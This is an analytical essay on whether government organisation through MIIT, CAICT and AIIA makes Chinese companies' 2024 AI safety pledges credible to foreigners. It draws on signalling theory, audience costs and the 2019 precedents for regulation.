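# Does state organisation make Chinese companies' AI safety pledges more credible abroad?

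## The pledges and the bodies that organised them

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺; the 2024 Commitments). These are six voluntary promises about how the companies build, test and describe their AI systems. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body that works under government guidance, published the text. AIIA's secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees and promotes the technology industry.

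The state's role is public, and foreign readers draw opposite conclusions from it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw MIIT's backing as a reason to trust the promises, because Chinese industry initiatives usually keep close to government priorities. A few months later the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the American think tank where Singer works, was more doubtful about a related body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that put its name to an expanded version of the pledges. Carnegie thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it hoped to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority remained innovation and growth.

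Under the backing reading, state involvement shows that Beijing will hold the companies to their promises. Under the messaging reading, it shows that the promises mainly serve China's standing abroad. The meaning of *anquan* (安全), the Chinese term in the title, is also disputed because it covers both "safety" and "security", including political security. Judging between these views requires looking first at what the companies signed.

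### The six promises

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) runs to fewer than 600 words in English, not counting the names. In a short preamble the companies present self-regulation as a way to support "high-quality development" and, in the English version, to earn the trust of the global community. The promises follow:

1. Each company designates a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up a specialised team to assess risks. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines", takes appropriate precautions with open-source projects, and manages risk from development through deployment.
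2. Before releasing or updating a model, the company has red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test it. With large models the testing concentrates on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, healthcare, finance and law.
3. The company guards its training data against poisoning, which means the planting of corrupt data that would distort the model. It encrypts operational data, controls access to it, and stops models from leaking business secrets or users' private material.
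4. It monitors the software and hardware on which its AI runs, carries out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and keeps an emergency procedure that makes clear who is accountable.
5. It discloses its safety measures. It also tells the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries, through model documentation or service agreements, for instance.
6. It does research on frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in embodied intelligence, meaning robots and similar machines. It shares the findings with the public.

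A careful cloud company would do much of this anyway. The third and fourth promises are ordinary data and network security, applied to AI. The list includes nothing about models that help someone build a biological weapon. Loss of human control comes up once, in the phrase about uncontrollable elements, and the companies promise only to study it.

The text also sets no deadline or penalty and names no one to judge compliance. The companies submit to "the oversight of all stakeholders", which could mean anyone. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on the subject, but acknowledged that they lack binding enforcement. Both judgements seem right, since most of the country's leading developers signed the same document but it contains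 little that an outsider could check.

### Who signed

The official English list gives legal names, some translated so literally that a foreign reader could easily miss DeepSeek, the best-known company on it, which appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research". "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" is 01.AI, the start-up that Kai-Fu Lee founded, and "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" is MiniMax. "Beijing Volcano Engine Technology" is the cloud arm of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Only that subsidiary signed, and it is unclear from the list whether the rest of ByteDance considers itself bound.

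The seventeen companies fall into a few groups. Six are large technology companies or their affiliates: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that build large language models. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI companies that made their names in areas such as face and speech recognition. The other three are the security software company 360 and two state-owned telecoms businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

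Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, is the most conspicuous non-signatory. Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a company whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1 at the time. More than a year later, China Daily's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 listed DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and Moonshot's Kimi as Chinese model families that had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. The other three makers had signed. StepFun, another model start-up, did not sign either, although one of its co-founders, Zhu Yibo, signed a scientists' statement in July 2025 that called for red lines on AI behaviour.

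AIIA described the seventeen as the "first" signatories, and five more had joined by July 2025. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). None of the five is known chiefly for frontier models, so they did not fill the gap among leading developers. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in January 2026.

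### From the ministry to the companies

MIIT did not sign the 2024 Commitments. It exerts influence through CAICT, which belongs to it, and in turn through AIIA, which CAICT largely runs. CAICT and other institutions founded AIIA in 2017 under the guidance of several central government bodies, including MIIT.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", 2026), by the ministry think tank CAICT, states that CAICT itself researched, drafted and published the pledges, with AIIA as its platform. It mentions no part for the companies in the drafting, though they may well have had one. The companies chose to sign, but the preamble's phrase "industry self-regulation" is a generous description of how the text was written.

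Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. CAICT used both titles for him in its notice publishing CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the expanded version of the pledges.

AIIA's meetings give some idea of how close it is to the ministry. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director-general in MIIT's science and technology department, gave a keynote speech and set out the ministry's priorities. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, attended as chair of the Strategic Committee that AIIA had created the year before. Gao Tongqing, one of the committee's vice chairs, is from China Mobile, which signed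 the 2024 Commitments. CAICT staff ran much of the event. A vice president of its AI institute hosted the opening, and Wei Kai, also of CAICT, presented AIIA's annual report.

Safety is a small part of what AIIA does. It has 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, including new ones for agriculture and smart ports. In 2025 it held 223 events and published 58 technical specifications. At the plenary, Gan listed four priorities, starting with AI chips and industrial models and ending with one that included industry self-regulation. Yu's five aims for AIIA in 2026 also ended with self-discipline. This order fits MIIT's job, which is largely to make the industry grow, though the order of points in a speech is weak evidence.

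CAICT does several jobs that a foreign reader might expect separate organisations to do. It drafted the pledges, runs AIIA's secretariat, and asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including the structure of their safety teams and their evaluation datasets. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also describes CAICT as central to national AI standard-setting and safety evaluation. Its main testing programme, the AI Safety Benchmark, is a joint project with more than 30 organisations and uses over a million test items. In February 2026 CAICT extended the benchmark's framework to cover deception and loss of control.

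So CAICT has the technical means to check at least some of what the companies promised, but foreigners might not learn the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT has previously published results without naming the models, so outsiders could not match a score to a signatory.

Companies must file their public AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a different body from MIIT. CAICT does not mention the CAC in its account of how the pledges came about. The part of the state that wrote the pledges promotes the industry and advises on rules, and a company's standing with it is separate from permission to operate.

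### The 2025 Framework and later rounds

CAICT led the release of the expanded version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework), on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank. CnAISDA hosted the session, where two officials spoke: Wu Wei, executive vice mayor of Shanghai, and Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Huo said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

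The first five promises stayed the same in substance. In the sixth, the drafters added an undertaking to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". They also removed the references to agents and embodied intelligence, along with the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the only place where the 2024 Commitments touched on loss of control. Concordia AI judged that the revision put slightly more weight on frontier safety. That is a fair description of the changes on misuse, but the revision weakened the wording on loss of control.

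The drafters did not define the frontier risks they had in mind, but Yu warned in his own remarks at the session that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 Framework contains none of those terms.

A seventh promise, which is entirely new, covers taking part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchanging experience of identifying and reducing risks. It also covers public science education and skills training to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. Narrowing that gap is a familiar theme of Chinese AI diplomacy and only loosely related to safety.

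For credibility, the change in who made the promises matters more than the change in wording. Companies signed in 2024, but the "members" of CnAISDA launched the 2025 Framework, and the text that CnAISDA and CAICT published lists no companies. The founding members that Concordia AI names are universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, including Peking University, Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. None is a commercial developer, and a university cannot commit a company such as Alibaba to red-teaming its models.

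CAICT says it will work with the "signing companies", apparently those that signed the earlier text, to put the 2025 Framework into practice through disclosure, testing and verification. It is unclear whether a company that accepted six promises in 2024 has thereby accepted a seventh. This confusion has led to disagreement. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts DeepSeek as absent from a "second round of commitments", a description that others dispute.

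AIIA resumed collecting company signatures in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed a set of commitments on the safety of AI agents. This restored, at least in name, a subject that had dropped out of the 2025 Framework. Concordia AI mentions the pledge only briefly, while discussing the security scare over OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China that winter, and gives neither the companies' names nor the wording. The mention is good evidence that AIIA has kept organising pledges, but it does not show how demanding they are.

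The closest thing to a later round of pledges was a narrower pact from a different association. According to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), the China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact in July 2026 on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign. Such pledges are evidently routine in Chinese technology policy, so foreign readers can infer less from the existence of one than they might elsewhere.

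### The Seoul Commitments

The 2024 Commitments had a foreign precedent in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which Britain and South Korea announced at an AI summit they hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Singer found that the two texts were similar, with some identical language, and concluded that the Seoul Commitments had probably inspired the later text. Governments also organised the Seoul round, but most of the signatories were foreign companies over which the two host governments had limited power.

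Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer does not take their absence as proof that they lacked interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit in Paris, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported from an updated British government list. Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI also joined then, bringing the total to twenty. CAICT gives the same total for September 2025, so it seems nobody else had signed by then.

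All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments also signed the 2024 Commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei signed only the Chinese pledge. Singer had hoped that a domestic pledge would help more Chinese companies join the international one. Two start-ups took that route within weeks of his article, but the largest companies did not.

The Chinese pledge and the Seoul Commitments both cover red-teaming, dedicated safety staff, and openness about what models can and cannot do. The Chinese pledge goes into more detail on data and infrastructure, and it has a line on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially strong. It lacks the red lines at the core of the Seoul Commitments. Seoul signatories agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to publish a framework explaining how they would assess such risks, and, in the extreme,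 to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that point. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release announcing the agreement, gave this last undertaking prominence and noted that the signatories included a company from China.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul signatories' thresholds is the clause in the first promise about "realistic safety risk baselines". Each company sets its own baselines, and the text requires no particular action when a model crosses one. Singer suggests an economic reason for the difference: the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked like a return to heavy regulation. This is a plausible guess about motive, but the practical effect is less uncertain.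 If a Seoul signatory released a model that exceeded its published threshold, outsiders could point to the broken promise, whereas a company that has promised only a "realistic" baseline can revise the baseline.

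## What would make a state-organised pledge believable to foreigners

A company gives up very little by promising a safety baseline it can later revise. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. Most of the 2024 Commitments fit that description, since the text sets no penalty for breaking them. Cheap talk can still carry information, and there is a well-developed theory of when it does.

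### When cheap talk works

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the theory with an imaginary job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two are equally likely. It has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give her whichever suits her. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can just ask her.

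Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor Sally's work. She wants that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. With the payoffs Farrell and Rabin chose, the employer then does best to give her the undemanding job. If Sally really is able, she loses out, and so has a reason to look for proof that is harder to give than a claim.

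A foreign government reading the 2024 Commitments is in roughly the same position as this second employer. Beijing would like foreigners to believe it will enforce the promises, whether it intends to or only wants good publicity. It might organise a pledge in either case, possibly in identical words.

In an intermediate case, where Sally wants to exaggerate her ability only a little, the employer can trust a vague claim from her but not a precise one. China and other countries share some interests in AI safety, such as avoiding an accident that spreads across borders. Foreigners may therefore be able to learn the general direction of Chinese policy from the pledges, but almost nothing about how thoroughly Alibaba tests a particular model. Farrell and Rabin add that people normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The backing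 and messaging readings are two answers to that question.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because it would be costly for someone who did not mean it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds that state leaders use. Leaders tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment, when they create a cost that they will incur only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do and that the model does not explain why.

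An AI developer could tie its hands by publishing a risk threshold and giving customers the right to cancel their contracts if it releases a model above that threshold. A government could sink costs by building an expensive testing centre before knowing whether any company would fail the tests.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two differences allow four combinations, so Quek added two kinds to Fearon's list. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

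| Signal | When the sender pays | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
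| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them through later actions | Investment in more interpretable models |

Under this scheme, the 2024 Commitments look like an attempt to tie hands, because the companies publicly promised to test their models. But a public commitment ties hands only if breaking it harms the company that made it. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director when the report came out, told Axios (2023) that it is a problem when a developer just says "Trust me" and gives up nothing by saying it. The report was meant to offer alternatives that "cost something if you back away".

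The size of the cost also mattered in Quek's experiments. Three of the four kinds of signal gained credibility only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were small. The experiments were not about AI pledges, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that small burdens, such as the progress reports that CAICT requested from signatories, will impress foreigners much.

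Even a large expense can be a poor signal of commitment if the sender would have paid it anyway. CAICT's testing benchmark presumably took a lot of money and work to build, but a ministry that wanted better products and more exports would have good reason to build one even if it had no intention of holding anyone to a safety promise. Foreigners need to see Beijing do something it would be reluctant to do unless it meant to enforce the pledge.

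CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes the coupling of public and private sector messages and actions as potentially "a powerful source of costly signaling". That seems to favour the view that state backing makes the pledges more credible, because seventeen companies put out the same message as CAICT, a ministry's think tank. However, CAICT drafted the text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the companies had reached the same position independently.

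Companies' interests may also conflict with those of their home country, and companies may weigh sacrifices differently from governments. A ministry might care about China's reputation at an AI summit, while a start-up cares about releasing its next model before a competitor does. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give an example of a company signal that involved this kind of commercial sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. The 2024 Commitments do not require signatories to delay a release in this way.

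### Who would punish a broken promise

Leaders usually tie their hands in international politics through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home for breaking a public promise or threat. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down does more political damage as the public confrontation goes on, so a leader who persists reveals something about their real intentions. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal more credibly than authoritarian states because their domestic audiences are stronger. If that is right, foreigners should start by discounting a promise from Beijing.

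The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputed this in 2008. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, summarise her three conditions for audience costs: a domestic audience can punish the leader, it dislikes backing down, and outsiders can observe this. None of these requires elections, and in a one-party state the audience could be other senior officials. Weeks found that countries responded with force to threats from single-party states about as often as to threats from democracies, which suggests that they took both about equally seriously. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) likewise estimates that democracies with an international rival had average audience costs similar to those of autocracies with legal provisions for removing a leader, a group that includes China.

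*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) identifies a different mechanism. Nationalist protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government because it may struggle to stop them and may face worse unrest if it then makes concessions. When Beijing lets people demonstrate against a foreign country, it takes a visible risk, so foreign governments can infer that it is serious. Weiss tested this on two crises between the United States and China and found that Beijing's handling of anti-American protests affected American beliefs about its resolve.

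Chinese citizens also seem to disapprove when their government doesn't do what it said it would. Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. In one experiment, some respondents read that China had stayed out of a foreign war, while others read that it had made a verbal threat and then backed down. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher in the second group. Failing to follow through also lowered approval of the government in a scenario about taking part in a UN peacekeeping operation, which is closer to a safety pledge because it involved a commitment rather than a threat. People objected mainly because they worried about China's international reputation. The respondents were internet users who tended to be young, urban and well educated, so they don't represent the whole country.

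Weeks and Weiss therefore have a good case that Beijing can sometimes make it hard for itself to back down. That case is much harder to extend to AI pledges. Most of this research is about military crises, where a leader who backs down is humiliated publicly and quickly. No Chinese leader signed the 2024 Commitments, and neither did MIIT. If a signatory skipped a round of red-teaming, the company would have broken its word, and citizens would have little reason to blame the leadership even if they found out.

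The vague wording makes punishment even less likely. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty. A promise to define "realistic" baselines seems closer to bluster than to an explicit threat, although safety promises are only loosely comparable to threats.

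The public also might not want to punish anyone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Chinese citizens might well feel the same about a safety promise that slowed DeepSeek.

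Even if citizens were angry, they would have few ways to organise. According to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), the state tolerates some complaints about AI, particularly about scams and job losses, and a Chinese court recently ruled it unlawful for a company to fire an employee because AI had taken over his job. But the independent campaign groups, labour activists, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers who might turn such complaints into pressure have almost no room to work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised state surveillance and a proposed national cyber ID, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

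Li and Chen were more optimistic about such channels. Many of their respondents said they would express disapproval through social media, government complaint offices or the National People's Congress. But those surveys are more than a decade old and concerned foreign policy, where angry citizens can present themselves as patriots. Someone complaining that a national champion had neglected its safety tests would be in a weaker position.

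That leaves two audiences that could plausibly punish a signatory. The first is foreign customers and governments, which could stop using its products. That would matter more to Alibaba, which sells cloud services overseas, than to a company that sells mainly in China. The second is the Chinese state, and the backing and messaging readings differ mainly on whether foreigners can rely on it to punish signatories.

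### Wanting, enforcing and seeing

Asking whether state involvement makes the pledges credible combines three separate questions: whether Beijing wants the companies to keep their promises, whether it can make them do so, and whether foreigners could tell if they had.

State organisation helps most with enforcement. Chinese executives have strong reasons not to defy the government. Wang gives the recent example of the AI company Manus. The authorities barred its executives from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the deal. A government with that much leverage could surely get a company to red-team its models. Foreigners who worry mainly that the companies will ignore their promises can reasonably take some comfort from the state's role.

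The state's role is weaker evidence of whether Beijing wants the promises kept. Officials may organise a pledge because they care about the risks, because they want a seat at international meetings, or both. Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a signal accurately reflects a government's intentions today but may still fail to reassure, because the officials may leave or change their minds. In a related "power shift" problem, a commitment that is easy to keep now becomes hard to keep once AI offers much larger gains. They have the United States in mind, but both problems apply at least as well to MIIT, given its interest in growth.

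A state that can enforce a pledge can also waive it. If MIIT decided in a year's time that a testing requirement was holding back a leading company, it could stop enforcing the requirement without a court or legislature preventing it, and perhaps without telling anyone. Foreigners would have to consider whether an independent enforcer was strong enough, but they have little reason to doubt the Chinese state's strength. Their concern is whether it will still want to enforce a pledge when doing so becomes inconvenient.

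State organisation does not by itself help foreigners see whether the companies comply. CAICT might even have a motive to withhold its test results, since a bad one would embarrass a Chinese company abroad. *Decoding Intentions* recognises a general tension between transparency and security, so some secrecy would be defensible. But foreigners who see no results cannot tell strict enforcement done in private from no enforcement.

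### An illustrative calculation

A simple probability calculation shows how much the pledge alone should change a foreign reader's mind. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that Beijing either will enforce the promises or only wants good publicity.

Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Beijing will enforce. She reckons that a government that meant to enforce would be 90% likely to organise a pledge like this one, and that a government that only wanted publicity would be 80% likely to. When the pledge appears, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

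(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.33

Her belief has gone from 30% to about 33%. The pledge was very likely in either case, so seeing it tells her little.

Now suppose the authorities publish a penalty against a signatory for breaking the pledge. This would be awkward for Beijing, because it would advertise a Chinese company's failure to the world. The reader thinks it 40% likely if Beijing means to enforce and 5% likely if it does not. Starting from the updated belief:

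(0.325 × 0.40) ÷ (0.325 × 0.40 + 0.675 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79

One published penalty raises her confidence from about 33% to about 79%. Even someone who started at 10% would rise to 50%. But the penalty has to be for breaking the safety promises. A fine for failing to censor political content would only show that the state can punish AI companies, which few people doubt.

She also learns something, though less, when no penalty appears. If none appears over a period in which she would have expected one with those same probabilities, her belief drops from 33% to about 23%. If the authorities punish a company in secret, she sees no penalty and wrongly becomes more sceptical.

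### Western governments organise pledges too

Little of this is unique to China. Britain and South Korea brokered the Seoul Commitments, and in July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, including internal and external security testing before release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the text, reported the White House's clarification that where the commitments mention particular AI systems, they mean generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Those promises therefore covered future models, not those already on sale. The White House also had an interest in appearing to have AI under control, and the administration that brokered the commitments left office eighteen months later. A Chinese reader could fairly have dismissed them as empty promises.

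The difference is one of degree and is greatest in visibility, partly because the Seoul signatories promised to publish their risk frameworks. In the United States, as Wang describes, courts, journalists, researchers and campaign groups take part in arguments over AI policy, and they often disagree with the government and with each other. Any of them can accuse a company of breaking its word. The company may not suffer for it, but foreigners are more likely to hear about the failure. China probably has the advantage in enforcement, since Beijing has more informal power over its companies than Washington or London has over theirs.

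Foreigners can also read too much into a government's links with its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The military researchers repeatedly treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was based in London and owned by Google's parent. Americans who assume that Beijing stands behind everything AIIA publishes may be making a similar mistake, though AIIA's ties to MIIT give them better grounds for that assumption.

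## The case that Beijing stands behind the pledges

Singer argued that MIIT's involvement gives the 2024 Commitments weight inside China and may show where regulation is heading. He did not predict that the ministry would punish companies for breaking them, so his view is more cautious than the assumption that Beijing stands behind everything AIIA publishes. He cited a precedent from 2019, which outsiders can check against published texts, but it is weaker than he made it sound.

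### Singer's argument

Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones. Singer therefore considers it critical that the 2024 Commitments had the implicit backing of important parts of the state, including MIIT, whose priorities an industry initiative would normally follow. If he is right, a company that ignored the pledge would risk displeasing its own government as well as foreigners.

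AIIA's membership is good evidence for the point about priorities. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) counted 567 members, of which 511 were companies. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, the top tier, and only 9% of ordinary members. Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that AIIA's activities reflect the central government's priorities, possibly ahead of the industry's.

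But a company can follow government priorities without keeping its promises. Growth ranks high among the government's aims for AI, and Singer suggested that this is why the Chinese pledge has no red lines. A company that follows MIIT's priorities would presumably keep the promises the ministry asks about and neglect the others, and foreigners can't easily tell which promises the ministry asks about.

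Singer's second argument was that AIIA's involvement has historically come before regulation. By his account, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). These became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees online, and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). The 2024 Commitments might therefore be an early version of future law.

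He also had an explanation for why China would write its own pledge instead of encouraging more companies to join the Seoul Commitments. Ideas last longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches a domestic version, in Party language, just before it joins an international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. This is a plausible account of how foreign ideas get accepted in Beijing. But a government that mainly wanted a better image abroad might do the same, so the pattern does little to show whether Beijing stands behind the pledges or is using them as messaging.

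### Two pledges from 2019

Singer's short account of the precedent may run together two different documents.

AIIA released the first, a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, on 31 May 2019 and took comments until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) contains all eighteen articles, which are very general. Signatories would keep AI "secure/safe and controllable", make algorithms explainable, protect privacy, avoid discrimination and help to write standards. They would also accept "society's supervision", and AIIA would revise and interpret the text. The draft has no penalties or complaints procedure, and it doesn't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes.

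This 2019 draft asked for more than the 2024 Commitments do on one point, human control. Under Article 5, companies would ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take over from it, to avoid the harm of losing control. In 2024, AIIA's signatories promised only to study "uncontrollable elements". AIIA therefore did not build steadily on the 2019 pledge, whatever happened to it in between.

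The second document came from AIIA's Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会). Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructed the committee's work partly from a slide deck on AIIA's website. In early 2019 the CAC told AIIA to create the committee to investigate how AI was affecting online content. CAICT led it, in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content.

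The committee drafted an industry pledge on recommendation algorithms, under which companies would keep people's data safe, let users make their own choices and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for systems that recommend news and financial content. Its work on deepfakes was more exploratory. In January 2020 it began asking companies to describe software that creates or detects deepfakes, and it built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. If either pledge influenced the later rules, it was probably this committee's pledge on recommendation algorithms.

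### What the later rules required

The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, under the name "deep synthesis". Sheehan traced the origins of several of the many requirements in the two sets of rules.

| Requirement in the final rules | Earlier origin |
|---|---|
| Users can switch off recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests | Companies promised to respect users' right to choose in the committee's pledge; the CAC's own content rules of December 2019 also mentioned this right |
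| Platforms promote "mainstream" values in top searches and hot topics | State media attacks on Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, in 2016 and 2017; then the same December 2019 rules |
| Platforms protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | A magazine exposé about food-delivery riders in September 2020 |
| Companies do not use algorithms for monopolistic practices | Probably the market regulator, which co-signed the final version |
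| Providers label synthetic content that could mislead the public | CAC rules on online audio and video from November 2019 |
| The rules cover all "deep synthesis", including generated text | Possibly a Tencent Research Institute report of May 2020, which promoted the term |

Only users' right to choose has a specific parallel in the committee's pledge. The phrase about a "positive and healthy online culture" resembles the requirement on mainstream values, but Party newspapers had been making that demand since 2016, well before the committee existed. The CAC was also issuing its own rules on the same subjects while the committee was working, so an idea that appears in both the pledge and the final rules could have come directly from the CAC.

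The wording gives Singer little support either. *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the full recommendation rules in English. The rules and AIIA's general pledge share themes such as privacy and transparency, but no provision looks copied. The closest match in wording is a call in both texts for companies to accept supervision by society, which is stock language in Chinese regulation. Sheehan quotes too few phrases from the committee's pledge to establish whether the CAC borrowed its wording.

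The rules also include the filing requirements and penalties that both pledges lacked. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must file details of it with the CAC within ten working days of launching the service. For many violations, officials can issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine was worth about $16,000 at the time, so suspending updates would hurt a big platform more.

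Sheehan claims only that the committee gave the CAC a chance to get to know the technologies and try out possible interventions, and gave outsiders a preview of where regulation was going. The word "preview" fits the evidence better than Singer's "foundation".

### The CAC wrote the rules

The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted both sets of rules. The CAC issued the drafts alone, and MIIT co-signed the final versions. The CAC had also asked for AIIA's committee, so a regulator that wanted to act had an industry alliance do some of the groundwork and then wrote binding rules itself.

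This weakens the comparison with the 2024 Commitments, because CAICT's account of their origins gives the CAC no role. AIIA and CAICT may have done similar preparatory work both times, but in 2019 they did it for the CAC, the agency that would later regulate. A pledge that MIIT's think tank produced on its own initiative might still lead to law, but the 2019 precedent is weak evidence of how likely that is.

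Some facts support Singer's view. According to Luong and Arnold, the CAC was one of the four central agencies that led AIIA's founding, so it is hardly an outsider there. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, now heads AIIA's Safety and Security Governance Committee, which was founded in September 2023 and whose tasks include supporting policy development. MIIT also now writes some rules itself. In 2025 it took the lead on a final regulation that requires ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science and technology, including AI, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The science ministry had led the earlier push for those reviews.

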